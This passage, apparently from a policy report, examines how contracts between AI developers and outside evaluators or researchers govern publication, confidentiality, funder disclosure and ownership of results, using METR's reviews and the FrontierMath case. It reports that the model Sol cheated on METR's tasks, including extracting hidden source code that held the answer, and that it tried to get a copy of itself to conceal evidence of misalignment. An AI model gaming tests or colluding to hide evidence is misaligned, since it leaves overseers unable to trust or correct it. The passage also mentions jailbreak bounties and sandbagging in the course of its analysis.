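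That report was favourable to OpenAI, so it is a weak test of an approval right. The Sol report is a better test. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The headline measurement, Sol's time horizon, depended on how METR treated cheating attempts. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours with an enormous margin of error if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

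OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report. According to a footnote in the report, the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. This is stronger evidence of the review's effect than a list of published reports, because METR had seen both the draft and the final version.

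Still, METR presented the incidents as reassuring, arguing that a company that finds and reports overt misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. It also judged that Sol fell short of the critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The report was therefore unflattering about the model but fairly favourable to the company. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI would have handled a report that was favourable to the model but unflattering about the company.

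In the same footnote, METR acknowledged that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could publish anything that rested only on information that had since become public, such as tests of the released model. The right to block could have done the most damage if Sol had been dangerous in a way that showed up only in its raw chain of thought or in OpenAI's internal incidents, because that evidence would have been non-public and OpenAI could have blocked the warning. For this reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

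An informal understanding also works better for METR than it would for most researchers, because OpenAI would face public criticism for blocking a well-known evaluator. A postdoc with the same contract and assurance would have little leverage if a new manager read the clause literally.

OpenAI's published contract excerpts suggest that its testers do not all have the same freedom to publish. Besides the approval clause for a "Supplier", the excerpts include a clause saying that confidentiality does not apply to results in a "Researcher's" academic publication if they come from a publicly released version. METR's account of its own position resembles the "Researcher" clause. A tester with this clause can publish results from the public model after launch, but by then users will already have the model.

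### METR's terms with Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangements with METR have changed quickly, and the 2026 reviews show several versions. In March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, found that Anthropic had on the whole represented the evidence clearly. It also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria and tried to mark where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence. This is useful because readers who cannot see a missing passage cannot judge whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

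In May, METR (2026) was more critical, concluding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic could have blocked publication of at least one of these critical reviews or redacted any part of it, according to a disclosure in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that catastrophic risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they found the risk report far from adequate for ruling out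 misalignment with confidence. These findings gave Anthropic an obvious reason to use its veto if it wanted to protect its reputation.

The terms became more open after a serious incident. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate. METR would have wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with the investigators, which their confidentiality duties would otherwise prevent. The agreement ran for eight weeks and both sides had to agree to any extension, so Anthropic could end the work after that by declining to extend it.

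Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered.

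Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can remove without a veto. The assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, far more than the categories it had announced in October, though the assessment may have run under separate terms. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

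METR's current approach, published in October 2026, makes this easier to detect. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

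METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. On 27 November, the chair of the British House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic to ask for the evidence missing from the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

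| METR's work | Power the company held | What METR reported about its use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's approval | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's veto, and redaction of any part | No redactions, minor changes |
| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed, main conclusions published |

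It is a little surprising that METR reported no damage to its findings under the two vetoes, while the weaker power left readers with much less evidence. Part of the explanation is probably that METR had much more confidential material to draw on in November, so the company had more to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

### The case for company review

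OpenAI argues that review makes deeper access possible. Testers who read a model's chain of thought, for example, might notice that it is deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI would be less willing to let them read it if they could publish whatever they saw. Besides the METR and Apollo reports, OpenAI cites an assessment of GPT-5 by the security firm Irregular, which appeared after the same review. METR agrees with much of this. It finds it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property, and thinks it is valuable for them to be able to share technical details in confidence.

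This is a strong argument for a review right and for a power to redact listed kinds of information, but it doesn't establish that the company needs a veto. Anthropic gave up its veto in the same announcement that gave METR far more access, so at least one leading developer decided it could protect its secrets without one. The arrangement is new, and Anthropic may regret it. But if OpenAI's review really is limited to confidentiality and accuracy, OpenAI would lose little by writing those limits into the contract.

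Accuracy is the weaker of OpenAI's two reasons. A company knows its model better than a tester does and will catch real mistakes, which is a good reason to let it comment. But many disputes about accuracy are really about judgement. METR's three figures for Sol came from the same runs, and a company with the final word on accuracy could have insisted on whichever one suited it. It is better to print the company's objections in the tester's report. OpenAI did something similar when outside experts reviewed its safety tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

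The developers' argument assumes that the public mostly needs a trustworthy verdict. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of these risks is too immature for that. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Otherwise nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some material must stay private. METR left its prompts and code out of its own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

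Cotra also observes that competing AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially awkward. Anthropic redacted the November assessment to avoid helping competitors. Both points can apply to the same paragraph, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would help outsiders judge the danger and also show another laboratory how to go faster.

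No contract wording can remove that conflict, but a contract can stop the company from resolving it privately. The author can ask for the right to state that the company removed something, what kind of thing it was and how much the conclusions depend on it. It would be better still to give the full version to an independent reader, such as a regulator or a scientist both sides trust. Anthropic's October terms are a useful precedent for the author's right to disclose removals, including for a university negotiating with a different developer.

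## Confidentiality clauses, including secrecy about the funder

A right to publish does little for researchers if the contract treats their results as the company's confidential information. Many publication clauses let the company remove only its confidential information, but the definition of that term is elsewhere. It may be in another clause of the grant agreement or in a separate NDA that the researcher signs before the first phone call. The same clause or NDA can also require the paper to omit the funder's name.

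### The parts of a confidentiality clause

The most important part of a confidentiality clause is its definition of confidential information. The narrowest definitions cover only documents and data that the company hands over and marks as confidential. If an engineer reveals something in a meeting, the company usually has to confirm in writing within a few weeks that the information is confidential. Many commercial contracts also cover unmarked information that a reasonable person would recognise as confidential. The company then doesn't have to mark every email, but the researcher has to guess what is covered. The widest definitions cover everything the researcher learns or produces during the project.

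Nearly every clause lists exceptions, which usually let the researcher share information that was already public, that they knew before the project, that they got from someone entitled to share it, or that they worked out without the company's material. The researcher normally has to prove that an exception applies. A dated copy of the test questions, saved before the company grants access, can settle a dispute about who thought of them first.

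Another exception covers disclosures that the law requires, such as a response to a court order. Public universities in the United States have to answer requests under state public records laws, so their lawyers tend to insist on this exception. It doesn't cover a disclosure that a researcher makes only because they think parents ought to know about a fault in a chatbot. US federal law separately protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but many dangerous faults in an AI model break no law. A researcher who expects to find such faults should ask for an express right to tell a regulator.

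The clause should also list the people the researcher may share the material with. A clause that allows sharing only with "employees who need to know" may exclude the ethics board, a co-author at another university and any doctoral students the university does not employ.

Confidentiality duties commonly last three to five years, and often longer for trade secrets. Those periods suit products that change slowly, but an AI developer can replace a model several times in five years. For information about how a model behaves, it would be more sensible to end the duty when the company releases the model, or after a year if it hasn't released it by then.

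When the project ends, the company can usually require the researcher to return or destroy its material. If that includes the model's answers, the researcher loses the evidence for the paper. Universities, journals and public funders commonly expect researchers to keep their data for years, and a researcher accused of inventing results would need the transcripts to respond. The simplest solution is to let the researcher keep one secure archive copy.

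### One finding under two definitions

Suppose a developer gives a university team early access to a study assistant for schools, along with internal safety rules that it marks as confidential. The team writes 200 conversations in which a 14-year-old hints at an eating disorder. In nine of them (4.5%), the assistant suggests ways to hide the disorder from parents.

If confidential information means marked company material, the team must keep the safety rules to itself but can report the nine failures. A contract that defines it as "all information obtained or developed in connection with the Project" makes the nine failures confidential too. None of the exceptions applies, because nobody had published the failure rate, the team didn't know it beforehand, no outsider told them, and they didn't work it out independently, since they needed the company's model.

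| Item | Marked company material only | Everything learned or produced |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety rules, marked confidential | Secret | Secret |
| The nine failures in 200 conversations | Publishable | Secret |
| The 200 test conversations, written during the project | Publishable | Secret |
| An engineer's remark on a call that the fault is an old one | Publishable unless the company confirms in time that it is secret | Secret |
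| The fact that the developer paid for the study | Publishable | Probably secret |

The wide definition would undermine even a moderate publication clause, such as one giving the company 30 days to request the removal of its confidential information. Even without a veto, the company could ask the team to delete the 4.5%, leaving a paper about how to write test conversations.

A researcher can prevent this by asking for a sentence stating that the project's results are not the company's confidential information. The company may reasonably object that results can contain secrets, since a model can sometimes repeat its hidden instructions word for word. The sentence can make an exception for passages that reproduce marked material. The "Researcher" clause in OpenAI's contract excerpts would not help this team before the launch, because it lifts confidentiality only for results from a released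 model.

### Paid testers and their NDAs

People who test models for money often have less freedom than university researchers. Some do red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Others enter bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of flaws. When OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that membership would not restrict their own research, but that projects would often come under NDAs or stay confidential indefinitely.

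In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak" of ChatGPT agent, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety challenge. Its NDA covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Keeping the prompts secret is justified, because a working one would help anyone who wanted the same answers. Secrecy about findings is harder to defend. On a plain reading, the NDA would bar a tester who succeeded in an afternoon from telling anyone how long it took, even though that fact would not show anyone how to do it.

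A better NDA would cover the prompt and the model's answers until the company fixes the flaw, and leave the tester free to say whether the attack worked. Testers who want such terms have to ask for them before they start work, and most have no university contracts office to negotiate on their behalf.

Confidentiality also affects how people talk outside their published work. METR, which handles secrets from several developers, has described the precautions it had in place in February 2026. It sorted information into six levels of sensitivity, and its policy covered relationships with developers and funding as well as technical material. Staff referred to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people knew which model it was. They practised answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

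METR's staff may repeat a published measurement that compares two models, but outside official communications they should avoid claiming that no laboratory has anything close to a certain ability. METR also warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that depends on developers' trust, but they also mean that some of the people who know most about unreleased models cannot casually tell a journalist that a rumour is wrong.

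### FrontierMath and the unnamed funder

A confidentiality clause can cover the funder's identity as well as the research findings. The contract may define the agreement's existence as confidential information or forbid the recipient to name the company. The best-documented case in AI research concerns FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI.

OpenAI gave Epoch AI money and technical expertise to develop the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the main terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

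The contract's publication terms were good because Epoch AI could report a bad score for an OpenAI model without asking anyone. But the contract also kept secret a fact that readers needed to judge the scores.

More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. They signed NDAs too, but these covered only the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The NDAs did not bar them from discussing the funder, but many did not know who it was.

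Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to name it before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but the announcement did not name OpenAI. OpenAI gave permission shortly before 20 December, when it unveiled its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. In the fifth version of its paper, Epoch AI added a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

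For about six weeks, outsiders had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI in effect needed OpenAI's approval to disclose that one fact, and it has not mentioned any deadline by which OpenAI had to answer. OpenAI gave permission just in time for a launch at which it used the benchmark as evidence of its model's ability.

In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors still didn't know about OpenAI's funding even after the o3 launch. The contractor thought most of them had believed that their problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use them. The secrecy matters even if OpenAI never misused the problems. Mathematicians might refuse to help an AI company build a better model, or ask for a higher fee than they would charge a nonprofit, but they could do neither without knowing who the customer was.

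Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. According to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), Besiroglu said Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, but accepted that it should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians.

Epoch AI later gave a fuller account in which it took more of the responsibility. The agreement did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It needed OpenAI's permission only to name the company publicly. Epoch AI could therefore have told every mathematician about the sponsorship before they wrote a problem, and it acknowledged that it should have communicated with them more systematically.

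The two explanations are compatible, since the contract did stop Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public. But Epoch AI disclosed less than the contract allowed, perhaps out of caution or by oversight. Contributors to any paid project can protect themselves by asking in writing who is paying, who will own the work and who will see it, and even a reply that the organisation cannot say is useful information.

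Epoch AI's problem would have been worse if it had been a university laboratory, because journals commonly require authors to disclose their funding. A researcher who promises not to name the funder may have to choose between breaking the contract and misleading the journal. A contract should always let the researcher tell contributors, ethics boards, journals and readers who the funder is, and preferably what access to data the funder has.

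### How far readers could trust the o3 score

The secrecy also raised a question about o3's score. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced the model. Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

A spoken promise not to train on the problems is hard to enforce, and even a written ban would not have stopped a company from using the test to choose between versions of a model. The chosen version would probably score slightly higher on that test than its ability warrants. OpenAI could run the commissioned problems whenever it liked, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch AI to test their models.

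Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Meyer's colleague that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose the business arrangement and any direct or indirect use of the problems in training. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the ownership terms meant that outsiders had to rely on the company's own account.

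Epoch AI planned to fix this with a holdout set, problems kept back for independent testing. Besiroglu said the set was unseen by OpenAI and already allowed independent verification. In its fuller account, however, Epoch AI said it was still finalising the set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would own them and receive the questions but not the solutions.

Withholding the solutions is still a useful safeguard, because a model cannot memorise answers that its developer doesn't have. Withholding the questions as well would be stronger, since a determined company could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. OpenAI had little reason to do this, and discovery would have done considerable damage to its reputation.

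A benchmark needs secrecy because anything published online may end up in AI companies' training data. But keeping the problems secret had another drawback, which took longer to appear: fewer people could find mistakes in them. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the full set.

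Public scrutiny would probably have caught some of these errors sooner. Epoch AI could have hired more outside checkers, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them the commissioned problems. When a test's owner is also one of the companies being tested, the contract could name an independent checker in advance, so that nobody needs the owner's permission later.

### What Epoch AI discloses now

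After the controversy, Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. It also contacted the mathematicians individually.

Epoch AI seems to have kept the public part of that promise. Its page for the corrected benchmark, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, including one of $22.7 million from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists paid work for AI companies, including Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI appears three times, for the original benchmark and for two projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data.

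Epoch AI may leave paid engagements worth less than $30,000 off the page, and it gives no amounts for the larger ones. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI is still a customer but not how much Epoch AI depends on it. Epoch AI does disclose that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Before accepting a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, but it lists this as one of several considerations, not as a condition.

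Changing the ownership may have helped more than any disclosure. In July 2026, Epoch AI launched a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems that it alone owns. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that anyone can buy access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI also disclosed that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. As a customer, OpenAI still gets a useful tool but has much less control over who else may use it.

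### Funding that goes unmentioned without a contract

A funder can go unnamed even when no contract forbids naming it. In April 2026, the San Francisco Standard reported that a coalition promoting a California bill on AI and children was "entirely funded" by OpenAI but had sought support from child safety groups without telling them so. OpenAI's name was also missing from the marketing on the coalition's website. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeated the main findings. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo before publication.

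The coalition lobbied and did not fund research, so the episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's research grants. It is more useful as a warning to nonprofits that a company can support a project through an organisation with a different name. A nonprofit asked to lend its name, volunteers or data to a project should find out who pays the organiser, even if it is offered no money.

OpenAI often discloses its support. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations, meant partly to test and challenge the company's policy proposals. In November, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced $2 million for a research network that will develop tools for measuring AI's effects on children. The company benefits from publicity about such grants, so it has little reason to hide them. Secrecy is more likely when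 the funder's name would make the work look less independent, which is also when readers most need to know who funded the work.

### Publicity clauses

A publicity clause sets out when each party may use the other's name. Companies tend to give themselves more freedom than they give the researcher. Under the June 2023 terms of its cybersecurity grant programme, OpenAI may use a grantee's name, project title, website and a short project description in its promotional materials. The grantee may use OpenAI's name or logo only to mention the award, unless OpenAI approves another use in writing.

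The permission to mention the award is valuable because it lets grantees disclose who funded them. The rest of the restriction is too broad for a research grant. A grantee who finds a security flaw in ChatGPT can hardly describe it without writing "OpenAI", and read literally, the clause requires approval for that. OpenAI almost certainly wanted to stop people from implying that it endorses their products, but a university should still ask for an exception covering factual statements in research, teaching and conversations with journalists.

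The same terms require applicants to tell OpenAI about any other funding for the project. A team whose contract with another company keeps that company's name secret could be unable to comply with both agreements. OpenAI also tells applicants to send nothing confidential, since it intends the research to be released for public benefit. The terms therefore place no duty of secrecy on the grantee. But they give a team that describes an unfixed vulnerability in its proposal little protection beyond a promise that only authorised staff will see it.

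Except where the law prohibits it, Anthropic may use AI for Science recipients' names, photographs, biographical details, voices and likenesses in its advertising, worldwide and forever, without payment or notice. Applicants grant this permission for the whole team, so a laboratory head who applies for credits could be promising the use of students' faces and voices without having asked them. It would be wise to ask each member first, and it is doubtful that the laboratory head's permission could bind a student who had never agreed.

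Anthropic may also ask winners to sign a separate publicity and liability release, and winners who do not return it within 14 days may lose the credits. Universities usually control how companies use their names in advertising, and two weeks is a short time for their lawyers to review an unfamiliar release.

The programme's rules put no matching limit on how recipients use Anthropic's name. That makes them better than OpenAI's cybersecurity terms for a researcher who wants to criticise the company, but worse for one who cares about privacy. The main problem is that the permission is permanent, so Anthropic could keep using a professor's photograph even after the professor had criticised Claude. A fairer clause would let the company announce the award and the project's title, and let the researcher withdraw permission for everything else.

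## Ownership and licensing of results, code and data

The ownership clause in a funding contract often determines whether other people can check an unfavourable result, because whoever owns a dataset or a test normally decides who else may see it. Researchers may be free to publish a paper and name its funder but still be unable to show anyone the data behind it. The clause is easy to skip because it seems to be about patents and royalties, which most studies of chatbots don't produce.

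### Background, results, data and feedback

A contract can set different terms for each of four kinds of material. For example, a hypothetical team tests a developer's study assistant for schools with 200 conversations and finds nine in which the assistant helped a child hide an eating disorder.

Background is what each side brings to the project. The developer brings the assistant and its safety rules, and the team might bring a scoring method from an earlier study. Each side normally keeps its own background and lets the other use it for the project. The Lambert Working Group, which wrote the British model contracts in the Lambert Toolkit, recommends settling early how to treat background. Its guidance, *University and business collaboration agreements* (2018), points out that listing the background separates it from the results. Without a list, the team might have to prove that it didn't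 develop the scoring method with the developer's money.

Results are what the project produces, such as new software, an improved scoring method and the finding about the nine conversations. The data are the 200 conversations, including the assistant's replies. Many contracts count data as results, but data should have a separate clause because nobody can check the finding without them. Feedback is whatever the team tells the developer about its product, such as an email suggesting that the assistant refer these children to a helpline.

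Ownership gives a company limited control over findings. In a study where nine of 200 conversations went wrong, copyright protects the wording of the team's test messages but not the finding itself. A developer that owns the results therefore can't use copyright to stop a professor from stating the 4.5% figure, and would need a confidentiality or publication clause. It can keep the conversations private, though, and then readers can't check the figure.

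### What universities usually accept

American universities generally expect to own what their staff produce and to license it to the sponsor. The University of California holds that it must generally own the results of sponsored research. Its *Principles Regarding Future Research Results* (1999) also require that its researchers can use their results in later research. The principles cover data and copyrights as well as patents, even if the university classes the agreement as a purchase or a sale of services. At UC Davis, a dean may have to approve terms that would limit the campus's own research with its data (UC Davis, 2025).

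The University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP) brings American universities and companies together to work out contract principles. According to its *Contract Accord 4* (2019), companies don't need to own findings and raw data that nobody can patent or copyright, and a free, non-exclusive right to use them is generally enough. The university should keep the original records and be able to give data to outside researchers who want to check a published result.

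The accord sets a good standard for a study of a chatbot, but a developer's lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply. It excludes testing services and accepts that companies may, in rare cases, expect different treatment for results that relate solely and directly to proprietary material they supplied. A failure rate measured on an unreleased model could plausibly fall under either exception. A university that wants the normal terms should describe the project as research in the contract and state that the university owns the data.

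The sponsor's licence can be fairly generous without restricting the researchers. According to *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), sponsors can choose a free, non-exclusive licence to use specified software and databases commercially, though it doesn't cover journal papers or student theses. If MIT staff make a patentable invention, the sponsor can seek an exclusive licence, but MIT doesn't set the price in advance because American tax rules require the price to reflect market value once the patent is available.

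Other universities offer an option, which gives the sponsor the right to negotiate for a licence or take one later. *R2B Contracts* (Anderson, Coblitz and colleagues, 2025), an article on British and American practice, describes an exclusive licence or an option as the typical compromise when both sides want to own valuable results. It lists company ownership and a company veto on academic use among the terms universities find difficult to accept.

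Under the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university can't transfer a patent on an invention that federal money helped to fund, even if a company paid for most of the work. The law gives little protection to research on how models behave, because the most valuable products of that research are usually test questions and transcripts, not inventions.

In Britain, a company can pay for more control over research results. Under the first Lambert model, it pays the full economic cost of the research, including overheads, and gets a free, non-exclusive licence. Under the contract research model, it pays the market rate and owns the results, and the university can't use them even for teaching.

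A funder can own results without having the power to suppress them. The British government's overview of the toolkit, *University and business collaboration agreements*, includes a fast-track agreement that Public Health England wrote for evaluating possible Ebola and Zika treatments. Under it, the company that developed the treatment owns the results, but they don't count as confidential information and the university may publish them, including "poor" or "negative" ones. An AI developer that insists on owning test results could accept the same terms, and if it refuses, a university could reasonably ask why.

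### The range of AI programme terms

Under OpenAI's cybersecurity grant terms, applicants keep ownership of all intellectual property in their proposal. The terms don't mention the results, so these would normally stay with the researcher or their university unless a later agreement provides otherwise. Applicants must also promise that they have permission for OpenAI to use any third-party material in the proposal "for its business purposes", and must cover OpenAI's losses if someone claims that the proposal infringes their rights, for example by including another laboratory's code.

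OpenAI asked for much more openness in another programme, announced in May 2023, a week before the date on those terms. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Each winner had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October 2023, about 14 weeks after the winners were due to be chosen. Winners also had to release any code or other intellectual property from the project under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change the code.

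The licence also benefited OpenAI, which planned to combine the teams' ideas and prototypes with its own research after the grants ended and could do so without buying any rights. Its competitors could also use the teams' work without buying rights, so the arrangement was fairer than an exclusive licence to OpenAI would have been.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have made this a general policy. It hoped its mental health grants would produce datasets, but the call for applications gave no ownership terms. Its 2026 call on teenagers didn't cover ownership either. Applicants to either programme would need to see the eventual grant agreement to learn whether OpenAI wanted any rights in the data.

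Google requires openness more consistently. Its academic awards, other than gifts, require software, models and other intellectual property to be open-sourced, although Google doesn't name a licence or a deadline. The parties can agree exceptions, which could protect a university that has good reason to withhold something but could also let Google keep results closed. A reader who finds no public code for a paper funded this way can't tell which happened.

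### Google.org's conditions

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, sets much more precise conditions on its share of the joint call on the safety of interacting AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* gives them in full. The examples in the table are invented.

| Output | Google.org's condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and other inventions | Apache 2.0 licence within three months of creation | A program that runs 100 agents in a simulated market |
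| Other intellectual property | CC BY 4.0 licence within three months of creation | Test questions and diagrams |
| Data | Freely available and searchable, subject to privacy law | Logs of the agents' messages |
| Rights that those licences don't cover | Public domain | A trade secret in the method |
| Patents | No applications | A new way for agents to verify each other |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the code, and gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. CC BY 4.0 lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit the author. Projects must also comply with Google's AI Principles, which are part of the terms and which Google writes and can revise.

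The three months run from creation, so a team that finishes its simulation program on 1 February would have to release it by 1 May, even if the paper appears a year later. Another laboratory could run the program and publish first. On a plain reading, the condition on other intellectual property also covers the manuscript, which would be a problem for a journal that demands the copyright. Google.org may not intend either result, but a university should ask before accepting the money.

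Applicants can decline these conditions in the application form. They then "remain fully eligible for consideration" by Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, the British government funder, but may not be eligible for Google.org's money. Their chances may still be lower, because they are competing for a smaller pool of money. Few programmes offer this choice, and applicants can make it before they have hired anyone.

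*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call from the Cooperative AI Foundation, shows the terms a project might get from another funder. Schmidt Sciences typically makes gifts and doesn't seek ownership of the results, which stay with the recipient under its institution's policies unless a grant agreement specifies otherwise. Each funder may add its own terms to the final award.

Google.org was more flexible in its $30 million call on AI for science, which closed in April 2026. According to the *Google.org Impact Challenge* guidance for applicants, it would "generally" require a permissive open-source licence "to the extent possible", and the sharing of datasets "where appropriate". A university that needs an exception from the stricter conditions could point to this wording. Terms other than openness may have kept the University of California from applying to that call, since Warner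 singled out indemnities, warranties and waivers of legal rights.

### How ownership affects unfavourable findings

Suppose the developer of the study assistant owns the 200 conversations, and the team publishes its 4.5% figure. The developer replies that the test messages were unrealistic. Readers need to see the messages to judge whether this criticism is fair, but only the developer can release them, and it could withhold them if they didn't support its reply.

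Ownership also affects what researchers can do after the paper is published. A team that can't reuse its own test can't check whether the developer has fixed the fault, or whether a competitor's assistant does any better. The developer can then describe the problem as solved with little risk of contradiction. Granting a right to reuse the test is a small concession for the developer, so researchers should ask for it even when they have to give up ownership. University ownership doesn't fully solve the problem, because an exclusive licence to the developer could also prevent reuse.

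OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath problems, which Epoch AI can't share without its permission, shows that this isn't only a theoretical concern.

A compulsory open licence makes suppression much harder. Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 are irrevocable for users who follow their terms, so the funder can't recall files once the team has posted them. Google.org's short deadline might also put the test online before anyone knows the paper's conclusions. It would also be embarrassing for a funder to try to block a paper after ordering the release of its data.

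Open licences cover only what the team has the right to license. The developer's safety rules are its background intellectual property, and a separate confidentiality clause could keep them secret even if they explain why the assistant failed. Releasing the data also doesn't replace writing the paper, because few parents will download 200 conversations and interpret them themselves.

### Objections to compulsory openness

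Releasing work openly can destroy its commercial value. UIDP's *Contract Accord 16* (2019) says companies may prefer proprietary code for the competitive edge that exclusive control gives them. A university that accepts Google.org's ban on patents also gives up possible royalties and may find it harder to start a company based on the work. These losses matter for a new security protocol but hardly at all for a study of bad advice to teenagers. UIDP also observes that source code had lost commercial value over the previous decade and that many companies were choosing to release theirs.

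Every author of a program, including students and visitors, has to approve its open release, and the team must comply with the licences of any code it borrowed. Those approvals are much easier to get at the start of a project than three months after a student has left.

A more serious objection is that published results could be misused. The call on interacting agents covers collusion and new security vulnerabilities, so some projects may produce working attacks. Google.org's conditions include an exception for privacy law but none for dangerous material. Read literally, they would require a team to publish an attack program within three months of writing it, even if nobody had fixed the weakness. Google.org would presumably agree to a delay, but the team should get that agreement in writing.

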